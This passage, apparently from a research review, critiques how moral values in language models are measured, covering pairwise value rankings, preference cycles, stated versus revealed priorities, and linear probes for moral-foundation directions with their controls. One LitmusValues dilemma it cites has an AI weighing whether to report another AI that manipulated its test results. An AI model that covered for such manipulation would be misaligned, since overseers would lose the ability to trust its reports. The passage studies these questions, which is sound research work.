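The same arithmetic can separate a preference from a position bias. If a model chooses honesty 90% of the time when that option comes first and 60% when it comes second, the log odds are 2.20 and 0.41. Their average, 1.30, estimates the difference in strength between the two values, and half the gap between the two log odds, 0.90, estimates the advantage of coming first.

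Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, applied this approach to more than 20 models with a test called LitmusValues. It covers 16 values drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's published principles. In one of its 3,000 dilemmas, an AI system discovers that another AI has manipulated its test results, but reporting this would halt clinical trials that are helping terminal patients. Chiu and colleagues treat each dilemma as a match between values and compute Elo ratings, as in chess. These use the same formula on a different scale, where odds of 4 to 1 correspond to a gap of about 241 points.

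The leading models from each developer all ranked privacy first or second, and put creativity, adaptability and learning near the bottom. Their rankings of care differed. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 placed it in their top three, while GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet placed it tenth and eleventh.

These ratings are harder to interpret than the expense-report example suggests, because most actions serve several values. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) describes a dilemma from a related dataset, DailyDilemmas, about whether a woman should disclose her health status. The labels for disclosure are honesty, vulnerability, courage, empathy, compassion and love. If a model chooses disclosure only because of honesty, the choice still counts as a win for the other five values. A value may therefore have a high rating because it often appears alongside values that the model favors.

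### When choices go in circles

Suppose a model chooses care over loyalty, loyalty over authority, and authority over care. These choices form a cycle, so no set of numerical strengths for the three values can reproduce them.

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) looked for such cycles in GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick, all with reasoning switched off. They took scenes from the Moral Foundations Vignettes and split care into physical and emotional care, which gave seven kinds of violation. For each pair of scenes, the model had to pick the morally worse one. Each model judged the 21 pairs at six levels of severity and in both orders, producing 12 complete sets of choices. The researchers read the probability of each answer directly from the model, so they didn't need repeated runs.

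In 36 of the 60 sets, one ranking agreed with the more probable choice in every pair, far more than chance would produce. The 21 choices in a set can form 2²¹ patterns, and only 5,040 of them match a ranking of seven items, so random choices would match a ranking in about one set in 400. Few of the rankings were firm, though. The model gave every choice in the ranking a probability of at least 90% in only eight sets, six of which came from GPT-5.2.

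Swapping the two options had a larger effect, changing the ranking or the pattern of cycles in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity level. In one set, Grok judged the violation of physical care the worst of the seven, but ranked it sixth with the options swapped. Different stakes can't explain this, because nothing morally relevant had changed. Position bias might also account for some of the apparent order. If the researcher lists the values in a fixed sequence, a model that always picks the first option will appear to rank them in that sequence, and swapping the options will reverse that ranking.

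Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 sets, as many studies do. This gave four of the five models a consistent ranking, with physical care first and loyalty last. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the individual sets, and Wasson and colleagues call it an artifact. That seems a little harsh, since averaging over both orders is the standard way to remove position bias, and an average can show a tendency that no single set shows clearly. But the average poorly predicts what a model will choose in a particular case. It may also reflect the severity of the scenes rather than the values, because human raters had judged the physical-care scenes more severe than the loyalty scenes at every level.

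### One ranking or several?

A cycle does not have to mean that a model chooses incoherently. It can arise when someone pools choices from several coherent rankings, a fact known from the theory of voting. Imagine that a model follows one of these three rankings each time, with equal probability:

- care, loyalty, authority
- loyalty, authority, care
- authority, care, loyalty

Care beats loyalty in the first and third rankings, so it wins two thirds of the time. Loyalty also beats authority two thirds of the time, and authority beats care just as often. The Bradley-Terry model would give all three values equal strength and predict 50% for every pair, so its results would not show the cycle or the three rankings behind it.

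Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested this idea on seven open models in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. One of their tasks used characters from the Moral Machine, an experiment about whom a runaway car should hit. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred sacrificing the old woman to sacrificing the athlete. Such cycles occurred more often than random noise around a single ranking would produce, even with wording and option order held fixed. A mixture of several Bradley-Terry rankings often predicted the choices better than a single one.

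For the Moral Machine task, the effective number of rankings was 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B, 2.4 for OLMo 3 7B and 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, compared with 2.6 for the human data. Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model contains a "parliament" of perspectives inherited from the many people who wrote its training text, but their control tasks weaken the case for this. When OLMo 3 7B was asked which of two American cities has more people, its effective number of rankings was 4.9, even though there is only one correct ranking of cities by population. Extra rankings can evidently come from patchy knowledge or other systematic errors, so finding them in moral choices is not enough to show that a model has several value systems.

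Wasson and colleagues also tested whether a mixture of rankings could explain their data, and it could in only 13 of 60 sets. This may not conflict with the results of Chawla and colleagues, even though the mixtures they fit are special cases of the ones Wasson and colleagues allow. The two studies used different models and materials, and a mixture can predict choices better than one ranking does without reproducing them exactly. A confident model can also fail the exact test very easily. If a model always chooses care over loyalty and loyalty over authority, every ranking in the mixture must put care above authority. The model then fails if it chooses care over authority only 95% of the time, although most people would say that its priorities were clear.

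### Priorities that move with the situation

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, compared questionnaire scores with answers to dilemmas for ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They wrote a public, a professional and a personal scenario for each of 12 pairs of conflicting values from Schwartz's circle. In one scenario, a country plans a dam that would secure its regional dominance but devastate ecosystems downstream, which sets power against universalism. The models answered freely, and GPT-4o scored how strongly each answer expressed each value.

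Benevolence and tradition scored higher than on the questionnaire in all ten models, and power and conformity scored lower in nine. When the prompt demanded an immediate, binding choice and warned that delay would cause systemic failure, security rose and hedonism fell in all ten models. Roles also had a strong effect. For 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, the score was highest when the model argued as a supporter of the value, lower when it had no role, and lowest when it argued as an opponent.

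Some of these shifts may reflect the scenarios more than the models. The scores are centred, so a rise in one value must be offset by a fall in others. The dilemmas set hedonism against only conformity and tradition, while the questionnaire measures it without an opposing value. The result with roles is also less surprising than it sounds, because a model that argues for security when told to is following an instruction. The pressure result is stronger evidence against the idea that models give values fixed weights, although a warning of systemic failure arguably raises the stakes for security itself.

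The comparison in LitmusValues depends less on tone. Chiu and colleagues ranked values that concerned humans separately from values that concerned other AI systems. On average across ten models, justice ranked 6.9 places higher (out of 16) and privacy 5.9 places higher when humans were affected. Giving privacy a single weight would hide this difference, which may still be reasonable, since it is unclear what privacy would mean for an AI system.

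An inconsistency is easier to criticise if the model is already committed to a principle. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, studied moral self-consistency within deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. They wrote three variants of each scenario for each theory and gave them to Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, GPT-OSS-20B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Gemini-based agents and human annotators translated the answers into formal logic statements about what is obligatory, permissible or forbidden, so the researchers could check every pair of answers for contradictions.

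The contradiction rate ranged from negligible to 78%, depending on the theory and the scenario. The upper figure warrants some caution because each scenario had only three answers, which give three pairs to compare, and because the translation into logic can introduce contradictions. The variants also emphasised slightly different moral tensions, which might justify different answers. All three models are small by current standards.

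According to MINT's research overview *Language Model Moral Competence*, an earlier study by Yuan and colleagues (2024) gave 20 models 1,730 dilemmas, each with two defensible options. The models chose truth over loyalty 93.48% of the time, which corresponds to a Bradley-Terry difference of about 2.66. Yet when the wording changed, the most advanced models chose consistently on only 60 to 80% of dilemmas.

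### The values that models mention

A forced choice can reveal priorities only among the values that the researcher put into the dilemma. Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, instead let models explain their judgments and counted the values that appeared in the explanations. Their Moral Dilemma Dataset contains 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, with 51,776 human judgments and the reasons people gave. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the posts so that models would be less likely to recognise them or side with the narrator.

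Russo and colleagues kept the whole distribution of human judgments for each dilemma. If 60% of commenters found an action acceptable, a model that matched them would also call it acceptable in 60% of its runs. The GPT models came closest of the ten models tested, but were still off by 25 percentage points on average. They did well where people agreed, but the error rose to about 34 points where people were evenly split, because the models often gave the same verdict in nearly every run.

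To compare models' reasons with people's, Russo and colleagues grouped 3,783 value expressions into 60 values. Nine of the ten most common values were the same for both, but the models' top ten made up 81.6% of their value mentions, compared with 35.2% for people's top ten. Autonomy alone made up 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

The human reasons came from a crowd, with about 32 judgments per dilemma, and a crowd will mention more values than most of its members would alone. A single person who judged all 1,618 dilemmas might also keep returning to a few favourite values. The models' narrow range is also partly a default, because prompts that listed values people tend to raise on the topic increased the diversity of the models' values by 13.1%. A model that often mentions autonomy may not rank it highly, since it can mention a value and then decide against it.

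### Do stated priorities predict behaviour?

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices show. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the distinction to language models by comparing the principles a model gives in answer to general questions with its decisions in detailed scenarios. Because the scenarios are made up, these decisions are weaker evidence of preferences than real choices would be.

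The values a model says are more important often differ from the ones it favors when choosing between actions. Chiu and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet which of two values was more important, for every pair of 16 values, and compared the resulting rankings with those from the models' choices in dilemmas. The rank correlation was −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked about it, but first when choosing between actions.

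In such comparisons, one badly worded question could distort the stated ranking. *Virtue Semantics* therefore uses several methods to estimate how much weight a model gives each virtue and checks whether they agree. Llama-3, Gemini and GPT-4 all showed at least some inconsistency between methods. For models that were consistent enough, the study combined the estimates and tried to predict which action the model would choose when virtues conflicted. Even the most consistent model's choices in simple dilemmas did not closely follow its estimated weights.

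In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) found evidence that part of the disagreement between models' stated priorities and their choices comes from forcing an answer. They repeated the LitmusValues comparison on 24 models but let the models reply "equal preference" or "depends". When asked about values in the abstract, the models gave one of these neutral replies 48% to 100% of the time. Dropping the neutral replies and ranking the values by the remaining answers greatly improved the match with forced choices in dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. So stated priorities can predict choices fairly well for some models, if we count only the preferences a model states when it could have stayed neutral.

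The agreement disappeared when Mahajan and colleagues allowed neutral replies in the dilemmas as well. Many models then declined to choose so often that their remaining choices gave no stable ranking, and correlations fell to around zero or below. Forced choices may therefore create some of the priorities they seem to measure. Giving a model its own stated ranking as an instruction before the dilemmas did not reliably improve the agreement, and reduced it for the Claude models.

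A model's answers can also depend on the format of the question. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) cites work in which several models were fairly inconsistent between multiple-choice and open-ended versions of a question. The best evidence that priorities predict something beyond the dilemmas comes from Chiu and colleagues. They compared 28 models' value rankings, based on choices in dilemmas rather than stated priorities, with the models' scores on HarmBench, which tests whether models comply with harmful requests. Models that gave privacy a higher rating tended to be safer (a correlation of 0.51), and models that gave care a higher rating tended to be less safe (−0.48). These correlations don't show that the values cause the behaviour, because a developer who trains a model thoroughly to refuse harmful requests may well train it to protect privacy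 too.

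## How is a moral value located inside a model, and how is the result checked?

Questionnaires and dilemmas record a model's answers, which depend on its values but also on habits such as agreeing with statements or picking the first option. With an open model, researchers can examine the activations that lead to an answer and look for a direction that represents a value such as loyalty. They can easily find a direction, but establishing what it represents is much harder because sentences about loyalty also differ from other sentences in vocabulary, length and tone.

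### From sentences to activations

The researcher starts with two sets of texts that differ in the value being studied. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) used pairs such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". Reblitz-Richardson's later study of the moral foundations reused the same pairs, 40 for each of six foundations (the usual five plus liberty). Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a pool of 1,200 candidate pairs from handwritten examples, and automatic filters removed pairs whose sentences differed too much in length or whose "neutral" sentence had moral content.

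The model then processes each text once while the researcher records the activations at every layer. Reblitz-Richardson averages these over all tokens, so every word directly affects the result. For example, the average includes the activation for "betrayed" even if the model makes no further use of that word.

Yu and colleagues use only the last token's activation, as do Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*. In these models a token's activation can depend only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's activation can reflect the whole text. But the model also uses that activation to predict the next token. If the text ends with a question, a direction found there may represent the coming answer rather than the story's content.

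Finally, the researcher fits a direction at each layer and tests it on texts that were not used for fitting. Both sentences of a pair should be used for fitting or both for testing, since they share most of their words.

### Two ways to fit a direction

A linear probe for loyalty is usually a logistic regression. It multiplies each number in the activation h by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and converts the sum into a probability:

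P(loyalty) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until P is close to 1 for the loyalty texts and close to 0 for the comparison texts. Dividing w by its length gives the direction.

Difference in means needs no training:

v = (mean of loyalty texts − mean of comparison texts) / (length of that difference)

The two methods can give quite different directions. Suppose each of a model's activations consists of only two numbers. The first depends mostly on how emotional the wording is and varies a lot from sentence to sentence. The second depends on whether the sentence concerns loyalty. Two neutral sentences have activations (−2, 0) and (2, 0), and two loyalty sentences have (0, 1) and (4, 1).

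The neutral sentences average (0, 0) and the loyalty sentences average (2, 1), so the difference in means is (2, 1). Dividing this by its length gives the direction (0.89, 0.45). Along this direction, the neutral sentences score −1.79 and 1.79, and the loyalty sentences score 0.45 and 4.02. One neutral sentence scores higher than one of the loyalty sentences, so no cut-off classifies all four correctly.

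A probe with weights (0, 6) and constant −3 classifies all four sentences correctly, giving both loyalty sentences a probability of 0.95 and both neutral sentences 0.05. Its direction is (0, 1), which has a cosine of only 0.45 with the difference in means.

The loyalty sentences in the example are more emotional on average. The difference in means includes this, while the probe leaves it out because it doesn't help with classification, so neither direction is the true one. In OLMo-2 1B, Reblitz-Richardson found cosines of 0.67 to 0.72 between the two methods' directions for the same foundation. He also tried a third method, which subtracts the sentences within each pair and finds the axis along which these differences vary most. That axis accounted for only 8 to 11% of the variation and classified poorly, probably because there were too few pairs for so many dimensions.

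### Loyalty compared with what?

The choice of comparison texts matters at least as much as the method. In a simplified example, a model's activations consist of four numbers, one each for whether a text describes a broken rule, a moral wrong, a matter of loyalty and a matter of care.

| Text | Broken rule | Moral wrong | Loyalty | Care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral event | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Breach of social convention | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
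| Cruelty | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Betrayal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Subtracting the neutral event from the betrayal gives (1, 1, 1, 0). This direction represents how a betrayal differs from an ordinary event, and most of that difference is not specific to loyalty. A text about cruelty would also score highly on it.

Subtracting the breach of convention gives (0, 1, 1, 0). This removes the broken rule and leaves the difference between betraying a friend and, say, wearing the wrong clothes to a wedding.

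Subtracting the cruelty vector gives (0, 0, 1, −1), which contains nothing about morality in general. This direction separates loyalty from care, but it also scores cruelty lower than a neutral event, even though neither concerns loyalty. A low score may therefore mean only that the text is about care.

All three directions could reasonably be called the model's loyalty direction. Yu and colleagues found that in the later layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Reddit posts about loyalty scored higher than baseline posts on a direction that contrasted loyalty with breaches of convention. When the contrast was between loyalty and authority, posts about the two differed by only 0.07 standard deviations. Depending on the comparison, a researcher could report that the same model represents loyalty or that it barely distinguishes loyalty from authority.

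### What near-perfect accuracy leaves open

On OLMo-2 1B, Reblitz-Richardson trained a separate probe for each foundation at each of the 16 layers. Accuracy on held-out sentences was between 87.5% and 100% for every probe, including those at the first layer. These scores are weaker evidence than they may seem, because each probe had 2,048 weights and a constant but only 64 training sentences (32 pairs). With so many weights, a linear probe can almost always fit its training sentences perfectly, even if the labels are random.

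Testing on held-out sentences catches this kind of overfitting, but there were only eight held-out pairs (16 sentences) per foundation, so one mistake lowers accuracy by six points. Even a perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 79%, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval. The best score over 16 layers is also biased upwards, since some layer is likely to score well by chance.

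In a control task, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced in 2019, the researcher gives words arbitrary labels and trains the same kind of probe on them. "Betrayed" and "greeted" might be in one class, for example, and "deceived" in the other. If the probe learns these labels as well as it learned the moral ones, high accuracy on the moral labels shows mainly that probes are good at picking out words. Xu and colleagues decided against control tasks and relied on other checks. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes for six non-moral properties, such as verb tense and grammaticality, and all of them reached 100% at their best layer, so perfect accuracy on a moral property is not unusual.

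Researchers can measure how accurate a probe could be from vocabulary alone by training a classifier on word counts, without a language model. Reblitz-Richardson found that such a classifier reached 86% accuracy on the pairs that contrast "betrayed" with "greeted". The probes on an early version of OLMo-2 1B averaged 96%, so vocabulary alone could account for most of their accuracy.

To reduce the influence of vocabulary, he wrote 200 more pairs that keep the main verb the same. "She lied to her parents to protect her younger brother" becomes wrong, or at least worse, when "protect" changes to "humiliate". Other pairs change whom the act affects, its consequences, or the roles of the people involved. He trained a probe on three of these four types and tested it on the fourth, which shares almost no contrasting words with the others. The probe's average accuracy was 84.8%, compared with 59.8%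 for the word-count classifier.

This test is the best evidence that the probes detect more than individual moral words, but it doesn't quite support Reblitz-Richardson's claim that the model derives moral valence from context. A word-count classifier treats "humiliate" and "hurt" as unrelated, whereas a language model represents them as similar, so a probe could transfer by detecting how pleasant individual words are. Some pairs count against this explanation. For example, giving bread to a hungry stranger is the better act in its pair, although "hungry" is a less pleasant word than its counterpart, "wealthy". A fairer baseline would use the model's representation of each word on its own. The test also separates good from bad acts in general, so it can't show that loyalty has its own direction.

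### Matching the comparison texts

If all the loyalty sentences are about people and half the neutral ones are about electrical circuits, a probe could do well by detecting people rather than loyalty. Matched neutral sentences prevent this because each has the same topic, structure and approximate length as its moral counterpart.

Matching also affects how similar the directions look. Reblitz-Richardson found directions for six non-moral properties in two ways. When he compared each property with its own matched neutral sentences, the directions were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.013. When he compared all six with the same 40 neutral statements, the average rose to 0.53, because every direction now included whatever distinguished those statements from the other texts. A researcher who used one neutral set for all the moral foundations would therefore find a large shared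 component even if the model had none.

Yu and colleagues had GPT-5 mini expand the Moral Foundations Vignettes to about 200 scenes per foundation, plus about 200 breaches of convention, and human experts reviewed the results. They had no matched pairs, but they checked the texts for length and sentiment. The scenes for the moral foundations were not uniformly more negative in tone than the breaches of convention, which is some evidence against a single direction for unpleasantness.

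Yu and colleagues also call the scenes comparable in length, which seems too generous. Loyalty scenes averaged 14.7 words and breaches of convention 11.9, with standard deviations of 1.5 and 1.8. If the lengths are roughly normally distributed, a random loyalty scene is longer than a random breach of convention about 88% of the time. A direction that separates the two sets could therefore substantially reflect their difference in length.

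Even when moral sentences are well matched with neutral ones, the two still differ in emotional charge. Reblitz-Richardson says the right control would be a set of emotional but non-moral sentences, each matched with its own neutral sentence, and that he has not run it.

### New wording

If a direction represents an ethical property, rewording a text without changing its meaning should make little difference to the text's score along that direction. Xu and colleagues tested this, and their results raise concerns about relying on probes.

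One study trained probes on the five parts of the ETHICS benchmark in six models: Gemma-3-4B, Mistral-7B-Instruct, Qwen-2.5 (7B and 72B), DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Accuracy was high, reaching about 95% for virtue ethics and 84% for utilitarianism in Llama. The study turned every item into a question with two options, A and B, using a different template for each part of the benchmark. For deontology, the question was whether a scenario should occur, and for virtue ethics, it was whether a described behaviour reflected a certain trait.

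After submitting the paper, Xu and colleagues ran three further checks and reported the results among its limitations. In the first, they reworded the test scenarios and found a low correlation between the probes' predictions before and after. They concluded that the probes partly relied on surface features of the benchmark's templates. They don't give the correlation figure or say how it varied between models, so we can't tell whether the problem affected all the probes equally.

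Steering the models along the directions that the probes had found changed how often the models chose option A over option B, but did not make their ethical judgments more accurate.

The third check concerned a correlation between the probes and the models' behaviour. In three models, answers varied more from run to run when the deontology and utilitarianism probes confidently disagreed (correlations of 0.29 to 0.36). A preliminary analysis suggested that harder or more ambiguous scenarios might cause both the disagreement and the variation. Xu and colleagues did not control for difficulty or correct the correlations.

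The format of the questions may explain the steering result. In the utilitarianism items, the probe had to predict whether scenario A was the more pleasant one, so the correct label always matched the correct letter. The researchers randomised which scenario came first, so a probe could not succeed by always guessing A. But a probe at the last token could still succeed by detecting which letter the model was about to choose. Steering along that probe's direction would push the model towards one letter regardless of the scenarios, which is what the researchers observed.

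Xu and colleagues maintain that some of their findings still hold, including that probes trained on one part of ETHICS transfer unevenly to the others. They argue that a probe that had learned only generic surface features would transfer equally well to every part. This is true of features common to the whole benchmark, but each part has its own template, and probes that had learned template-specific features would also transfer unevenly.

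A paraphrase test would show how the moral foundation directions respond to rewording. Reblitz-Richardson describes one but leaves it for future work, arguing that transfer between types of sentence is a stronger test than paraphrase and two other standard controls combined. That may be right for his 200 pairs with constant verbs. But he did not run the transfer test for the separate foundations, so neither test covers the loyalty direction.

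### New texts

Another way to check whether a direction depends on a particular set of texts is to apply it to texts that someone else wrote. Yu and colleagues found their directions from the expanded vignettes and tested them on Reddit posts that human annotators had labelled with a single foundation. They measured the probability that a random post about a foundation scores higher than a random baseline post, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Even at the layer with the best separation, the median across seven base models was 0.56 for loyalty and 0.61 for authority.

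These results are statistically well above chance, but far below the near-perfect accuracy that probes reach on texts like their training data. Yu and colleagues describe the foundations as highly separable, which the Reddit figures do not seem to justify. Part of the drop is expected because real posts are messier than one-sentence vignettes and annotators make mistakes.

A researcher who looked only at the best layer would miss that the scores had the wrong sign in some layers, where posts about a foundation scored lower than baseline posts. Averaged over the foundations, this happened in 33% of layers in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and 4% in the instruction-tuned version.

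Reblitz-Richardson compared the directions he found in OLMo-2 7B from his own pairs with those he found from 30 of the original vignettes. For the same foundation, the cosine between the two directions ranged from 0.07 for authority to 0.21 for liberty, with loyalty at 0.17. Random directions in that model's 4,096 dimensions would typically have cosines of about 0.016, so the agreement is real but small. The same method, applied only to his own pairs, gave directions for different foundations an average cosine of 0.41 (at a slightly earlier layer). His loyalty direction thus seems closer to his directions for other foundations than to the loyalty direction from the vignettes.

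The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, for two reasons. With only five vignettes per foundation, each vignette direction is a noisy estimate, which lowers the cosines between datasets. The comparison also uses the same neutral set for all the foundations, which raises the cosines within each dataset. Even so, the result does not support the idea that a few dozen sentences are enough to find the direction for authority in a model.

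A direction can also still distinguish a value in new kinds of text when the probe's cut-off no longer works. Suppose that neutral sentences score 1 and loyalty sentences score 3, with the cut-off at 2. If longer, narrative texts all score three points higher, neutral stories score 4 and loyalty stories score 6. The probe then classifies every story as loyalty, although it still ranks the loyalty stories above the neutral ones.

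Reblitz-Richardson's probes classified poorly when he moved them from short sentences to stories about dilemmas, and for authority and loyalty they were close to chance. Yet for every foundation, they scored the moral story higher than its matched neutral sentence in more than 95% of pairs. A general direction for moral content would also pass this ranking test, so passing it doesn't confirm that the loyalty direction is specific to loyalty.

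### Stability of the direction

Many directions can classify the same few sentences correctly. In the example with two numbers, a probe direction tilted slightly from (0, 1) would still separate the four sentences. This is hardly a problem for classifying texts, but it is a serious one for measuring angles between directions.

Bootstrapping estimates how much a direction depends on the particular sentences used. Reblitz-Richardson drew 32 pairs at random from the 32 training pairs, with repeats allowed, trained a new probe, and calculated the cosine between its direction and the original one. He did this 200 times for each foundation and layer, and counted a direction as stable if the average cosine was above 0.8.

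In OLMo-2 1B, none of the six directions passed at layers 0 to 2. From layer 6 onwards, all six passed at every layer, except authority at layer 8. His conclusions about the arrangement of the foundations therefore rest on layers 6 to 15. In the 7B model, 110 of 192 combinations of foundation and layer passed, and fairness passed at 7 of 32 layers. The 7B model has twice as many dimensions, but the number of training pairs was the same.

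Average cosines rose gradually, from 0.74–0.79 at the first layer to 0.80–0.85 at the last, so the line at layer 6 is less sharp than it sounds. A cosine of 0.8 also still leaves an angle of about 37 degrees between the new direction and the original. Bootstrapping makes the directions look somewhat more stable than they are, because each random draw contains about 20 of the 32 original pairs, some more than once, and so each new direction comes from sentences that also produced the original. Thirty-two new pairs would probably give a direction further from the original.

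### Noise tests

Two probes that classify everything correctly have the same accuracy, even if one does so by a wide margin and the other narrowly. Reblitz-Richardson proposes to distinguish them by adding random noise to the test activations and finding the level at which accuracy falls below 60%. He calls this level the critical noise.

The second number in the earlier example is 0 for neutral sentences and 1 for loyalty sentences, and the probe's cut-off is 0.5, so every sentence is 0.5 away from it. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 lowers the probe's accuracy to 84%, and noise with a standard deviation of 2 lowers it to 60%. The critical noise is therefore about 2. If the sentences were twice as far from the cut-off, the critical noise would be about 4.

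But if every activation in the model were eight times as large, the critical noise would also be eight times as large, even though the model would separate the sentences no better. This is a problem in OLMo-2 1B, where activations grow about eightfold from the early layers to the late ones. The late layers tolerated 7 to 15 times as much noise as the early layers before Reblitz-Richardson scaled the noise to the size of the activations, and only about twice as much afterward.

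With the same correction, the critical noise changed little between training steps 4,000 and 36,000, from 13.8 to 15.0. Without it, the critical noise fell from 18.3 to 4.7, which made the model's moral representations appear to become fragile. Accuracy stayed near 95% over the same period.

Some differences remain after correction. Reblitz-Richardson trained copies of an early version of the model on fables, on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", or on writing by Darwin. Probes reached 74 or 75% accuracy on all three copies. The copy trained on repeated statements had the lowest corrected critical noise, at 1.37, compared with 1.75 and 1.87 for the others. This evidence is weak, since the 95% interval for its difference from the fables copy runs from 0.01 to 0.91. Noise tests also did not show that a model encodes any moral foundation more robustly than the others, because the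 estimates for care, sanctity and the rest overlapped too much.

### Does the model use the direction?

A direction can pass all these tests and still have no effect on what the model writes. A probe is a separate classifier that the researcher adds, and it can use any information in the activations, including information that no later layer uses.

Suppose the later layers in the two-number example compute the model's verdict from the first number alone. The probe would still detect loyalty perfectly from the second number, but changing that number would not affect the verdict. The researcher therefore has to change the activation and observe the output to find out whether the model uses a direction.

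Ablation removes the direction. If v is a direction of length 1, the new activation is

h′ = h − (h·v)v.

Removing the component along v = (0, 1) turns an activation of (4, 1) into (4, 0), which keeps the information about emotional wording and erases the information about loyalty. Steering instead adds a multiple of v. Either way, the researcher should check whether the change affects loyalty more than other values, and whether a random direction would have had a similar effect, because any sufficiently large change to a model's activations will alter its output somehow.

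Reblitz-Richardson ablated the foundation directions in OLMo-2 7B and measured the effect on the model's continuations of 48 prompts. Removing a foundation's direction affected that foundation's continuations more than the others at every layer he tested, and the difference grew from 0.12 at layer 4 to 0.32 at layer 14. This comparison controls for damage that affects all foundations equally, but he did not ablate random directions for comparison, and he calls the result preliminary. It is also unclear whether the effect is moral, because removing a direction learned from sentences about betrayal could make words about betrayal less likely without changing how the model judges betrayal.

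A failed intervention is also hard to interpret. When Xu and colleagues steered their models without improving ethical accuracy, they took this as further evidence that the probes had captured features of the task. The result with paraphrases makes that plausible. But a model may encode the same information in several directions, or use it at a different layer. Changing one direction at one layer could then have little effect even if the model relies on that information.

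## Does a model hold one moral dimension or several?

The best current evidence suggests that small open models hold several moral dimensions that share a common part. This evidence is the angles between the directions for different moral foundations, which would be close to zero if a model had only one moral dimension. Two other studies, which used Reddit posts and a benchmark of ethical theories, also report several dimensions, but a model with only one could have passed most of their tests. Nobody has established what the common part represents.

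### Six directions and what they share

Reblitz-Richardson measured the cosine between each pair of his six foundation directions. At layer 7 of OLMo-2 1B, the 15 cosines ranged from 0.19 (care and authority) to 0.33 (loyalty and authority) and averaged 0.26. The average stayed between 0.23 and 0.27 in the layers where he considers the directions stable, and no pair had a negative cosine at any layer. He classifies the arrangement as integration because these values are clearly above zero but far below 0.95, his threshold for collapse.

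Two related models gave similar averages, ranging from 0.19 to 0.24 in OLMo-2 7B and from 0.22 to 0.29 in OLMoE-1B-7B, which passes each token through only a few of its subnetworks. The same institute, Ai2, trained all three models on comparable text, so their similar results are weak evidence about models from other developers.

If all 15 pairs had a cosine of exactly 0.26, 38% of each direction's squared length would lie along an axis shared by all six, and the other 62% would differ from one foundation to the next. The shared axis is the sum of the six directions, each scaled to length 1. The squared length of the sum is 6 (the dot product of each direction with itself) plus 30 × 0.26 (the dot products of each direction with the five others), which makes 13.8, so the sum has a length of 3.71. The dot product of any one direction with the sum is 1 + 5 × 0.26 = 2.3. The cosine between each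 direction and the shared axis is therefore 2.3/3.71, or 0.62, and squaring this gives 0.38.

For k directions with a cosine of c between every pair, the same steps give

shared fraction = (1 + (k − 1)c) / k.

This is also the fraction of variance along the first principal component, the axis that accounts for the most variation in a set of vectors, if the analyst does not subtract the average vector first. Reblitz-Richardson measured 0.379, while six perpendicular directions would give 1/6, or about 0.17. He points out that the fraction follows from the cosines, so it adds no independent evidence.

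The 38% figure is rough. Sampling error makes directions look more distinct than they are. If each estimated direction had a cosine of 0.8 with the one that unlimited sentences would give, and the errors were unrelated, a measured cosine of 0.26 would correspond to a true cosine of 0.26/(0.8 × 0.8), or 0.41, and the shared fraction would rise from 38% to about 51%. The figure also depends on the method used to find the directions. At the first layer of OLMo-2 1B, difference in means gave an average cosine of 0.41, compared with 0.22 for the probes.

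Reblitz-Richardson found, however, that the cosines rise when moral content gets into the neutral sentences. He treats 0.22 to 0.27 as a lower bound because he filtered his sentences carefully, but any moral content the filters missed would make that range too high.

### Is the shared part moral?

A cosine of 0.26 is hard to interpret without a comparison, so Reblitz-Richardson built the six non-moral directions described earlier. Their average cosine was 0.013 when he used matched neutral sentences and 0.53 when he used a single neutral set. The 0.013 figure is the relevant one because he also matched the moral sentences. When he resampled the sentence pairs, the moral average exceeded the non-moral one by 0.22, with a 95% interval from 0.20 to 0.24. The non-moral probes all reached perfect accuracy, so their low cosines are not due to a failure to detect the concepts.

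This shows that matched sentences and linear probes do not create a shared component by themselves. It is weaker evidence that the component is specifically moral, because the six non-moral properties (sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number and topic) have little to do with one another, while the six foundations are all kinds of moral concern. It would be surprising if cruelty and betrayal did not share a direction, but there is little reason to expect the past tense and a positive mood to share one.

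A fairer comparison would use six related but non-moral categories, such as illness, accident, hunger, bereavement, fire and flood, each with its own matched neutral sentences. This would also provide the missing control for emotional charge. Reblitz-Richardson's existing set contains sentiment, but one emotional property isn't enough to test whether emotional properties share a direction.

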